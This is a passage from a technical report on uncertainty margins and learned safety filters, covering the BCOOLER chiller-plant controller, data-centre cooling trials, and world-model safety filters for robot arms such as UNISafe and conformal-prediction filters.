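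Some of the entanglement comes from using a finite number of models. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) examines the entropy split for classifiers with N models. Five fully confident models choosing between two classes can only agree, split four to one or split three to two. More generally, some combinations of the noise and missing-knowledge figures are impossible when the noise figure is below log(2)/N. For the most confident predictions, this forces the missing-knowledge figure to be the smaller of the two. In the paper's experiments, missing knowledge fell to about 20% of the total for the largest networks, while larger ensembles raised its share. A low missing-knowledge figure from a few large networks is therefore weak evidence that little knowledge is missing.

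Several remedies add information that the predictions alone don't contain. Bergna and colleagues train on synthetic tasks in which the true signal and noise are known, which works as far as the real task resembles the synthetic ones. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) estimates the noise first and holds it fixed while fitting the distribution over weights. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that in Bayesian networks the ratio of the two kinds of uncertainty is highly sensitive to the prior, and rescales each kind with its own factor. *JUCAL* does the same for ensembles of classifiers, because when one kind is too high and the other too low, a single correction would make one of them worse.

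A controller can also work with a less accurate split between noise and missing knowledge. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a method called Infoprop to separate the two in simulated runs, then only compares the missing knowledge against a threshold. Simulated runs stay within the region where the model is sufficiently certain, and training treats leaving that region as a failure. A threshold requires a roughly correct ranking of states and a sensible cut-off, whereas a penalty weighted by β also requires the estimated amounts of missing knowledge to be accurate.

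## Uncertainty margins in a cooling controller for commercial buildings

A controller can also account for missing knowledge by staying further below an operating limit where its predictions are less certain. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a provider of building management systems, tried this on real equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes their algorithm, BCOOLER, and its tests on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

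At each site, BCOOLER controlled a chiller plant, which makes cold water for air conditioning. Chillers draw heat out of the water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. Normally a rule-based controller decides which machines run and gives each one a setpoint, a target such as a water temperature. BCOOLER made these decisions instead, once every five minutes. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

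The plant had 59 limits on its settings, which software can check before it sends anything to the equipment. Another 24 limits, such as the maximum water supply temperature, applied to later sensor readings, so checking them requires a prediction. Small violations were tolerable, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get facility managers to quantify how bad they were. The controller could not guarantee that the readings would stay within the limits, because the weather and the building's demand also affect them. Luo and colleagues therefore designed BCOOLER to respect the 24 limits if its predictions are right, and added a margin in case they are wrong.

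### One decision, step by step

1. The controller reads 50 sensor values and generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the 59 limits on settings. Most are close to the current settings and a few are further away.
2. An ensemble of ten networks predicts 25 quantities for each combination: the average power over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 limited readings will reach in that time.
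3. For each quantity, the controller computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten predictions. If a reading has an upper limit u, the controller rejects every combination for which μ + kσ is greater than u.
4. On 95% of occasions, it chooses the remaining combination with the lowest μ + kσ for power. On the other 5% it explores, choosing at random but favouring a low μ − kσ, so that disagreement now counts in an action's favour.
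5. The building management system runs its own safety checks and can change the settings before they reach the equipment.

Luo and colleagues set the multiplier k to 1. (They write it as α, which this report uses for the CVaR level.) If no combination remains after step 3, the rule-based controller takes over until an operator switches BCOOLER back on.

To illustrate the margin with invented numbers, suppose the controller is comparing three candidates and the water supply must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) for the next 15 minutes.

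| Candidate | Peak temperature, μ and σ (°F) | μ + σ | Power, μ and σ (kW) | μ + σ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2, 0.2 | 44.4 | 300, 4 | 304 | chosen |
| B | 44.7, 0.5 | 45.2 | 285, 5 | 290 | rejected |
| C | 44.5, 0.3 | 44.8 | 290, 15 | 305 | allowed, not chosen |

B needs the least power and its mean peak is below the limit, so a controller that used only the means would choose it. But five of the networks predict a peak of 44.2°F and the other five predict 45.2°F, and adding the resulting margin of 0.5°F to the mean puts B over the limit. Of the other two, C has the lower expected power, but the networks disagree more about it, so A is lower by 1 kW once the margins are included.

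During exploration, the controller would be more likely to choose C, at 275 kW, than A, at 296 kW. Running C would produce data on whether its power is that low. B remains excluded even during exploration, because the controller applies the temperature margin before it decides whether to explore.

### What an engineer can reconstruct

An engineer with a log of these figures can tell which limit excluded B and why. The mean of 44.7°F was acceptable, so the cause was disagreement between the networks. Repeating the calculation with k = 0 shows that the margin raised predicted power by 15 kW at this step. For the settings that BCOOLER applied, the engineer can compare the predicted peak with the thermometer reading 15 minutes later, nearly 300 times a day. Luo and colleagues published no such comparison, although it would be the most direct test of the margin.

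The log cannot settle whether rejecting B was right, because nobody ran B. Nor does it explain why five networks predicted 45.2°F.

The team used BCOOLER's decisions for diagnosis. When the filter left no candidates, they traced the rejections and found limits that contradicted each other. They also regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the rule-based controller's. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if a limit hadn't excluded it, and the team and Trane then relaxed that limit. The facility managers had never had to write down their limits so rigorously.

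Predictions in physical units can also explain a decision that looks like a mistake. BCOOLER once set a chiller to 47°F although the supply limit was 45°F. The chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor, so this setpoint produced water at 45°F. The networks had learned the offset from the data.

Luo and colleagues chose a fixed 15-minute window over discounting partly because facility managers find it easier to understand. Anyone in the plant room can check a forecast such as "The supply will peak at 44.7°F within 15 minutes", but no meter reading corresponds to a discounted sum over an infinite future. They also had technical reasons. For example, the usual step-by-step training targets are awkward for predicting a maximum or minimum.

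Because the window is short, the margin does not cover anything that happens later. One limit allowed a chiller to switch on or off only once every two hours, so turning one off safely requires a forecast of two hours' cooling demand. The team used a hand-written rule to set the number of running chillers.

### What the margin leaves out

Each network learns to predict the average peak that follows an action, but not how much the actual peak varies around that average. Suppose all ten networks predict 44.9°F, and changes in demand move the actual peak by a standard deviation of 0.5°F. The disagreement is zero, so the controller allows the action. If the variation is normally distributed, the water will exceed 45°F about 42% of the time.

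BCOOLER has an equivalent of β, the weight Depeweg and colleagues gave to missing knowledge, but no equivalent of γ, their weight for noise. More data can therefore shrink the margin without making the plant any steadier. A wide margin doesn't prove that an action is unsafe either. *BCPPO* (2026), a paper on a training method for safe reinforcement learning, points out that networks can also disagree because their training was unstable.

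The multiplier k also has no stated probability. Engineers may associate one standard deviation with 84%, the share of a bell curve that lies below μ + σ. That would be correct if the true peak were one more draw from the same bell curve as the ten predictions, which the training does not ensure. Even then, the 84% would apply to each limit separately, so an action right at the margin for three independent limits would satisfy all three only about 60% of the time. To attach a probability to the margin, the team would have had to calibrate it against outcomes that the networks had not trained on, as some robot safety filters do.

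The controller also uses the same k for temperature and power uncertainty. Raising it to protect the temperature limit therefore makes the controller less likely to choose settings with uncertain power use, even though that uncertainty has nothing to do with safety. Separate multipliers would let an operator adjust the two independently.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines an ensemble's predictions by CVaR instead. With ten networks and a level of 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two most pessimistic predictions, which is 45.2°F for candidate B. An engineer may find this easier to interpret than a multiple of σ. But this CVaR averages over networks rather than outcomes, so, like BCOOLER's margin, it leaves out the plant's noise.

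### Networks that ignored the actions

BCOOLER's early models shared a serious mistake, so disagreement between them could not reveal it. When the team varied the settings, the predictions often didn't change, because the networks were relying on the sensor readings alone.

The training data caused this problem. The rule-based controller was deterministic and had kept many settings constant, so a network that ignored them still had a low average error when predicting energy use on the logs. But a controller chooses by comparing settings, and a model that predicts the same outcome for all of them can't help it choose. Ten such networks would also tend to agree with one another, so the margin would be small even though their predictions were useless for this purpose.

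The team responded with unit tests, which they named after the small automatic checks programmers run on software. Engineers first stated a relationship they expected, and the team checked it against the historical data. For instance, at a load of about 200 tons (700 kW of cooling), running two chillers takes more energy than running one, while at 800 tons it takes less. Each test starts from one recorded situation and changes one setting, for example by moving the chiller temperature 0.5°F, while keeping everything else fixed. It compares the predicted change with the expected one.

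A few dozen relationships produced too many tests to inspect by hand, so the team scaled each error to the typical size of the effect and averaged the results into a single score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

To improve the score, the team gave each group of predictions its own short list of inputs. A forecast of water flow, for example, may need only the flow setpoint and readings from a few nearby sensors. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but they accepted that to get models that responded to the actions.

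The networks still missed the effect of the number of condenser pumps, which use a lot of power. The team solved this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. BCOOLER had varied its settings, whereas the old controller's settings had moved together too closely to separate their effects.

A later hotel project had a similar problem. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, first trained a valve controller on a simulator that looked up similar moments in the building's logs. On some units, the simulator associated open cooling valves with hot rooms, because the existing controller opens the valves when rooms are hot. A policy trained on it could learn that cooling heats a room. The team abandoned the simulator and now trains directly on recorded transitions. One of their checks, similar to BCOOLER's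 unit tests, counts how often the new policy departs from the old one in the physically correct direction.

Unit tests suit a readable risk estimate because an engineer can judge them without knowing anything about neural networks. But they cover only the mean predictions, so a model could pass them all and still have a margin that is far too small.

### Three months on two live plants

Outdoor temperature and building use affect cooling energy so strongly that a before-and-after comparison would be uninformative. Luo and colleagues alternated BCOOLER and the rule-based controller daily, and discarded the first two hours after each handover. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. Each test lasted three months.

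BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane's engineers had tuned the old controller beforehand, so the savings at an average plant might be larger. The savings were greatest in cool weather and at low load. When the plant runs near full capacity, the controller has fewer choices. The savings also grew during the test, possibly because of more data, software fixes or autumn weather, but the team could not tell which.

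The evidence on whether BCOOLER stayed within the limits is less precise. Luo and colleagues report that it met them most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. They chart the rates for one site but give no percentages. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them until the team corrected the definitions. The result supports the claim that BCOOLER saved energy without clearly worse compliance, but it doesn't show that the margin prevented violations.

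Overall compliance figures can also hide a problem with one limit. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a learned controller for an Australian university's chillers went below their minimum load more often than the rule-based controller did, for short periods when demand was low. The paper still rates the learned controller's overall adherence to constraints as superior. An operator worried about wear on the chillers would want a separate figure for minimum-load violations.

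Luo and colleagues did not test BCOOLER's components separately. They had no accurate simulator, and comparing two versions on the real plant would have required running both long enough to cover a range of weather. So nobody knows how k = 1 compared with k = 0, or whether a fixed safety distance, such as half a degree, would have worked as well. Other protections were also active. The plant automatically returned to the old controller after a violation beyond the tolerated amount, and both companies could switch BCOOLER off whenever a recommendation worried them.

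### When caution stops the work

A larger k does not always make a controller safer in a useful sense. In the invented example, k = 2 excludes candidate C, whose peak temperature with margin rises to 45.1°F. Above k = 4, the margin excludes A as well, and the old controller takes over. A building then loses only the energy savings, but a robot without a competent fallback may stop doing its job.

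Excessive caution can also perpetuate itself, since a controller gathers no data on actions it never tries. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in safety critics, networks that predict the future harm from an action, such as collisions or time spent in a hazard. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) had proposed training such a network to overestimate the probability of failure. But the overestimate can spread across safe and dangerous situations alike, until the predictions are too uniform to indicate which way the policy should move.

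The Uncertain Safety Critic overestimates costs mainly where its predictions are uncertain. It measures uncertainty with one network instead of an ensemble, scoring each training example by how sensitive the network's weights are to it. The pressure to overestimate grows with this score and doubles where the predicted cost is above average. A second step moves the predicted costs of the most uncertain examples towards those of similar, better-understood ones. This keeps unfamiliar situations from looking dangerous permanently, but it assumes that similar situations have similar costs, which is false where a small change sharply raises the cost, as at the edge of a cliff.

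Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations and an 83% smaller error in the slope of the predicted cost. Both figures depend on the baseline. The example for the 40% is a simulated car that has to press the right button among hazards. Its average training cost was 6.01 with the new method, compared with 9.50 for an agent with no safety mechanism. An ordinary safety critic reached 5.96 and a conservative one 5.57, both slightly better than the new method. The 83% is relative to the ordinary critic on another driving task, where the slope error was 0.10 with the new method, 0.58 with the ordinary critic and 1.95 with the conservative one.

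Excessive caution is easier to see in the trained policies. In the full version of *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) ran each policy ten times on an easier and a harder button task, both with a cost budget of 5 per run.

| Method | Easier task: success, cost | Harder task: success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 90%, 71.4 | 100%, 31.3 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 50%, 0 | 0%, 0 |
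| Conservative safety critic | 70%, 7.9 | 80%, 14.1 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 100%, 15.9 | 100%, 13.6 |

The ordinary safety critic had a perfect safety record on the harder task because its car never pressed the right button. The Uncertain Safety Critic always completed the task but incurred about three times the permitted safety cost. It stayed within the cost limit on two of the study's six tasks. Safety costs varied widely between runs, so ten runs are too few to rank the methods finely, but they show that a violation count means little without a measure of task completion. BCOOLER's energy savings are therefore useful evidence, because a controller that rejected nearly every action could not have achieved them.

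Bethell and colleagues also compared their uncertainty score with actual errors in predicted cost, and found that larger scores went with larger errors almost throughout. BCOOLER's ensemble has not yet had this kind of check.

### Plant control in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent result from a live system came from a controller with no explicit risk figure. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used it to control the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The operator let them control 4 units in a room at first, then 6, and finally all 10 or 11. Over about 2,000 hours, the researchers observed no violations of the temperature limit, and the ratio of cooling energy to server energy fell by 14–21%.

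That percentage covers only the units in the server rooms. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly further, and the figure excludes any extra work for the chillers. BCOOLER's savings covered a whole chiller plant's energy use, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Zhan and colleagues build safety into the reward. For each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the reward subtracts an amount proportional to ln(1 + exp(T − limit)), where T is the sensor's reading. The logarithm is 0.69 at the limit, 0.31 one degree below it and 0.05 three degrees below it, so the policy has an incentive to stay some way below the limit. A further term in training keeps the policy's actions close to those in the logs. Both terms encourage caution, but neither gives an operator a figure for how close a particular decision comes to the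 limit or for the model's uncertainty.

They also built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they could run tests too risky for the data centre's operator to allow, an option BCOOLER's team did not have. Their policy kept the temperature there within a stricter limit of 22°C, but two competing learning methods exceeded it as they saved energy. Removing a term that enforces a physical symmetry in the model reduced the energy savings.

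Good results alone may not persuade operators to trust a controller. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, cite surveys in which the share of data-centre respondents who trust AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, partly because the decisions lack transparency. Their system tests each policy in a digital twin, a simulation updated with live sensor data, and experts review the result before the policy is used. In case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, it cut energy use by up to 4.09%. The test shows operators what the policy is expected to do, but this prediction is only as reliable as the twin.

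It is still difficult to make a learned controller behave safely at first. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) compared a learned controller in a house with one that plans using an engineered model. They estimate that the learned controller would take about a third less engineering effort than the other to set up in another house, but they had trouble making its initial behaviour safe.

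Ali and colleagues avoid that risk by running their hotel controller in shadow mode on 104 units, where it recommends valve positions but nobody carries them out. The controller learns a return distribution with implicit quantile networks, but its safety does not depend on that distribution. Fixed rules limit valve movement to 10 percentage points per five-minute step, and training cannot loosen them. Shadow mode can reveal strange recommendations before they do harm, but it can't show whether following them would save energy or keep guests comfortable. Ali and colleagues leave those questions to a pilot in which the controller operates the valves.

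## Safety filters for robots that plan with learned world models

BCOOLER's engineers could require the water supply to stay below 45°F because the plant has a thermometer in the right place. A robot arm pulling a block out of a wooden tower has only cameras and joint sensors, which don't measure how close the tower is to collapsing. People can label images of collapsed towers, but they can't easily define a limit for the moments before a collapse. A safety filter for such a robot therefore has to learn from images which actions will lead to failure. It checks each action that a task policy or human operator proposes and replaces it with a backup action if necessary.

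### From images to a safety value

The filter's predictions come from a world model with two main parts. An encoder compresses the camera images and joint positions into a list of numbers called the latent state. A dynamics model predicts how actions change this state, so a computer can try out sequences of actions without moving the robot. The world model learns from recorded images and actions, and nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced a filter of this kind, LatentSafe, whose latent state had 544 numbers in one simulated task.

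A classifier trained on labelled images gives each internal state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the failure has already happened. Reachability analysis then computes from which states the robot can still avoid failure. The safety value V satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is the worst margin that the robot will encounter from now on if it always takes the safest action. Unlike a return, it doesn't add anything up, so a long safe stretch cannot compensate for one failure.

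Suppose the margin is 1 for an upright block, 0.3 for a tipping block and −1 for a fallen block. Suppose also that a tipping block will fall whatever the robot does. Its safety value is then min(0.3, −1) = −1, even before it falls. An upright block has a value of 1, because a gentle pull keeps it upright. The filter allows the gentle pull and overrides a hard pull that would tip the block. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulated sequences, the safety value turned negative at step 14, and two blocks had fallen completely by step 28.

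If engineers define the margin as the distance to an obstacle, V is the closest the robot will come to it, in metres. Here the margin is a classifier's output, so a value of 0.3 is not a distance or a probability. Only the sign of V has a clear meaning, and only if the world model is right. The designers use reinforcement learning to approximate V, because solving the equation exactly is infeasible for hundreds of numbers.

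The approximation can be good. In a simulated driving problem with a known exact solution, LatentSafe avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where avoidance was possible, compared with 246 for a filter that had access to the car's true position. In 50 simulated attempts to lift a block from between two others, LatentSafe reduced the share of runs with a fallen neighbouring block from 36% to 20%, and the robot completed the task in all the other runs.

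Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter that estimates the risk of failure as a number between 0 and 1, which is easier to read. Blocks fell in 28% of runs with a threshold of 0.1 and in 22% with a threshold of 0.05, but at the lower threshold the robot left 70% of runs unfinished. This filter performed worse in this test than the one with the less readable output, and its thresholds did not indicate the failure rate of a whole run.

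### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar situations

LatentSafe relies on the world model even in situations that the training data never covered. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates the danger with a simulated car. The world model's training data never included the car driving into a certain rectangle. When the model predicted what would happen if the car entered it, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A safety value learned from such predictions would be far too high.

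Their filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks that predict the next internal state. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance represents noise. UNISafe measures how much the networks disagree, using a faster variant of the entropy split that Depeweg and colleagues used to isolate missing knowledge.

The score depends on how large the disagreement is relative to the noise. For example, two networks might each predict a single number, with means that differ by 1. If both predict noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 0.38. With a standard deviation of 2, the same gap scores only 0.03.

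The networks evaluate the current state and the proposed action together, because a wrongly predicted next state can look ordinary. Seo and colleagues tested this on the car by replacing the networks' disagreement with a score for how unusual the predicted state was. That filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe.

### A threshold from conformal prediction

The filter still needs a threshold above which disagreement counts as unfamiliar. Conformal prediction sets it by ranking the scores of recorded runs. Suppose an engineer scores 19 runs that the networks did not train on and wants a new run to exceed the threshold at most 10% of the time. The method calculates 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, rounding up if the result is not a whole number, and uses the 18th smallest score as the threshold. Say this score is 0.62. If the new run comes from the same source as the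 other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, which means scoring 0.62 or less.

The calculation requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 scores is equally probable, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the networks. Single steps within a run aren't exchangeable, because each step depends on the one before, so Seo and colleagues rank whole runs. A run's score is the level of disagreement that all but a small fraction of its steps stay within.

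The experiment with a real tower of blocks used 30 calibration runs and set both allowances to 10%, so the threshold was the 28th smallest score. A new run from the same source as the training data is then guaranteed, with a probability of at least 90%, to have at least 90% of its steps at or below the threshold. The 90% probability is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 30 runs, the probability for a particular set varies with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

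This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not ensure that the filter will catch unfamiliar situations. An infinitely high threshold would satisfy the guarantee without ever raising an alarm. Even if familiar steps rarely exceed the threshold, most alarms will be false when unfamiliar steps are rarer still. This weakens Seo and colleagues' argument that a step above the threshold is reliably unfamiliar. The guarantee also no longer strictly applies once the filter starts to intervene, because the runs then differ from those in the calibration set. Seo and colleagues describe it as an assurance about one component, not about the safety of the whole system.

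### Adding disagreement to the state

UNISafe treats an unfamiliar step as a failure. With u for the disagreement, c for the threshold and κ for a positive scaling constant, the margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(c − u) }

Suppose the threshold is 0.62, and a twisting pull that never occurred in training produces a disagreement of 0.8. The second term is negative, so the filter rejects the pull even if the classifier gives the predicted result a margin of 1. Reachability analysis uses the new margin, so the filter also avoids states from which every course of action leads to a known failure or an unfamiliar step. An alarm triggered only by high disagreement would come too late in such states.

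During operation, the filter overrides an action if its disagreement exceeds the threshold or if the next state's safety value is too low. If the backup action's disagreement also exceeds the threshold, the robot can halt and ask for human help. In a demonstration with the block tower, the robot kept working when the target block had a new colour, but halted when the images changed much more.

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car, with training data from 1,000 expert runs that avoided danger and 50 random ones. UNISafe classified 5% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 30% for LatentSafe. From 181 difficult starts facing the obstacle, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of cases and LatentSafe in 63%. Across about 10,000 starts of all kinds, the two filters performed almost equally (97% and 98%), and with 500 random runs in the training data their accuracy was identical.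 Modelling unfamiliarity therefore helped most when the data contained few failures.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results cover 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
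| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe but overrode about five times as many actions. The version in the last row, which does not separate noise from missing knowledge, had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left far more runs unfinished. Separating the two therefore made the filter less obstructive but did not make it safer.

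The team also trained a policy with a penalty on disagreement, much like Depeweg and colleagues' β term. Without a filter, this policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26%, though a third of runs were then left unfinished. In this task, penalizing disagreement during training was a poor substitute for checking each action.

In the hardware test, a Franka arm replayed 50 action sequences that had each brought the block tower down. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 19% of actions, while LatentSafe overrode 8%. Because the test included no successful sequences, it doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a run that was going well.

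### Networks that agree on a wrong prediction

Disagreement between the networks can fall while their predictions get worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) used four simulated tasks to train world models of the same type as UNISafe's, then compared imagined runs of 50 steps with the simulator's results for the same actions. When a run started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in runs from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The imagined runs had drifted towards situations that were common in the training data, where the networks agree. The models also predicted higher rewards than the actions earned.

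Disagreement was still informative about single steps. UNISafe's check of the proposed action covers only one step, so it is better supported than the safety value, which comes from imagined runs of up to 30 steps. But even short-range warnings can fail. In a driving simulator, *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) found that ensemble disagreement detected obstacles no better than chance (a score of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing).

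In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car learned from 1,500 runs on normal ground and then entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. This failure doesn't contradict the conformal guarantee, which only limits false alarms.

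A third filter, ACoFi, failed on the same car. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes the filter, which compares the safety value predicted for an action with the value computed after the next image arrives. If the prediction was too optimistic, the filter becomes quicker to intervene. But both values come from the same learned function, which was trained on the wrong speed. In the slippery zone, the two values were consistent with each other for several steps, so the filter didn't adapt.

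### Measuring the error as it happens

Cao and Bansal's own filter checks the world model against the camera images. After each step, the encoder computes the actual internal state, and the filter measures how far this is from the predicted state. In the car experiment, this distance rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone.

The filter converts past errors into a radius q, an allowance for how far the next prediction may be off. A fixed threshold would be unsuitable because errors change during a run, so Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference. The radius is the level that a fraction 1 − α_t of past errors stayed within, and α_t changes after every step:

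α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of misses, and λ sets how quickly α_t adjusts. Cao and Bansal chose α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each miss then lowers α_t by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Four steps without a miss offset one miss, so α_t stays level only if about one step in five is a miss.

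This argument works for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not, but it controls only the average over a run, so the misses could all occur in the few seconds when the robot is in danger.

The filter then evaluates the action pessimistically, by searching for the lowest safety value within the radius around the predicted state. In an invented example, the predicted state has a value of 0.4, the filter intervenes at 0.15 or below, and the value falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.25 and the filter allows the action. With a radius of 1, it is 0.10 and the backup policy takes over. The search uses gradient descent, which may miss the true minimum.

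A very large radius would include internal states that don't correspond to any physical state, so the filter caps the radius. The cap comes from fixed conformal prediction on held-out runs, much like UNISafe's threshold. At the start of a run, when the filter has few errors to learn from, it sets the radius to the cap.

### How much the coverage guarantee promises

Cao and Bansal prove a guarantee for runs of any length T. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then with a probability of at least 1 − α_cal the share of steps with an error outside the radius is at most

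α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ)

The term α_traj is the share of steps that may exceed the cap in a typical calibration run, and α_cal is the share of runs that may break this limit. The last term, which equals 17/T with the chosen settings, allows for the time the radius needs to adapt.

In the simulated arm task, α_traj was 0.1 and α_cal was 0.05. For a 100-step run, the theorem therefore guarantees with 95% probability that the error will be outside the radius at most 47% of the time. On the real arm, both values were 0.25. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is 56%, with 75% probability. For runs of up to 30 steps, the limit is above 100% and therefore meaningless. Actual coverage may be much better, but these guarantees are too weak to serve as a safety case.

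The guarantee also covers only prediction errors. Accidents can still happen if a state within the radius has the wrong safety value or the backup policy fails. Cao and Bansal point out that filtering may violate exchangeability if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. They also note that their filter is reactive, because the radius can grow only after an error occurs.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

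In the simulated task, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 runs and compared their filter with LatentSafe, UNISafe, ACoFi and no filter. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then created mismatches by changing the time step or feeding the model delayed images. Their filter had the highest success rate under these conditions. UNISafe had fewer failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

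Which filter is better depends on how bad it is to leave a task unfinished. Cao and Bansal argue that breaking a vase is irreversible, whereas an arm that has stopped can continue later. By that standard, UNISafe did well under these mismatches. The comparison also used an intervention threshold of 0.15 for every filter, although their safety values may not be on the same scale. When Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe on hardware, they gave LatentSafe a threshold four times as high to make the test fair.

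A real Franka arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

- In normal conditions, all four filters rescued a significant number of the failed throws.
- When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter both rescued many, since the jerk was unfamiliar as well as badly predicted.
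- When the images were ten frames old, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as the new one. The old images looked familiar, so UNISafe's disagreement stayed low.

The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 milliseconds available, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. Replays also hide UNISafe's tendency to stall, because the recorded actions continue whatever the filter does.

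### Reading the record of an intervention

UNISafe can log the disagreement and the safety value so that an auditor can see why the filter took control at a particular moment. If the disagreement was above the threshold, the proposed action was unfamiliar. The raw disagreement score is hard to interpret, but anyone can understand and check its rank, such as "higher than in 28 of the 30 calibration runs".

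If only the safety value was low, the cause may be a known hazard or penalties for unfamiliar steps further ahead. The auditor could check for a known hazard by computing a second safety value from a function trained without the disagreement term. If that value was also low, the model predicted a kind of failure that was in its training data.

Cao and Bansal's filter can log the measured error, the radius, and the safety value before and after the pessimistic search. If the value was already too low before the search, the world model itself predicted the hazard. If it became too low only afterwards, the allowance for error caused the drop. An auditor should then check whether the radius reflected recent errors or was at its cap because the run had just begun.

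The team also trained a decoder that turns internal states back into images. In one intervention, the worst state within the radius decoded to a picture of the vase toppling. An operator will find such a picture far easier to understand than a change in V, but it comes from another learned network, and Cao and Bansal concede that the state behind it may not be physically possible. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, also object to distance in general, because two nearby internal states can correspond to very different physical situations. They instead limit how far the predicted distribution may shift and exclude unfamiliar states. On a Franka arm, this reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

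All of these filters still have the problem that their limits have no physical unit. An engineer can judge whether a margin in degrees is large or small, but nobody can convert Cao and Bansal's caps (2.0 in simulation and 4.5 on hardware) into centimetres of vase movement or compare them with each other. Retraining the world model changes the scale, so a limit that a regulator approved for one version would be meaningless for the next. Shields computed from explicit probabilities avoid this problem.

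### What the encoder leaves out

An encoder can also discard information about a hazard before it reaches the filter. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's internal states for the two scenes were almost identical, and the filter made the same decision for both in all 600 pairs. Cao and Bansal's error measure probably wouldn't help here, because the predicted and observed states can match perfectly when both omit the block.

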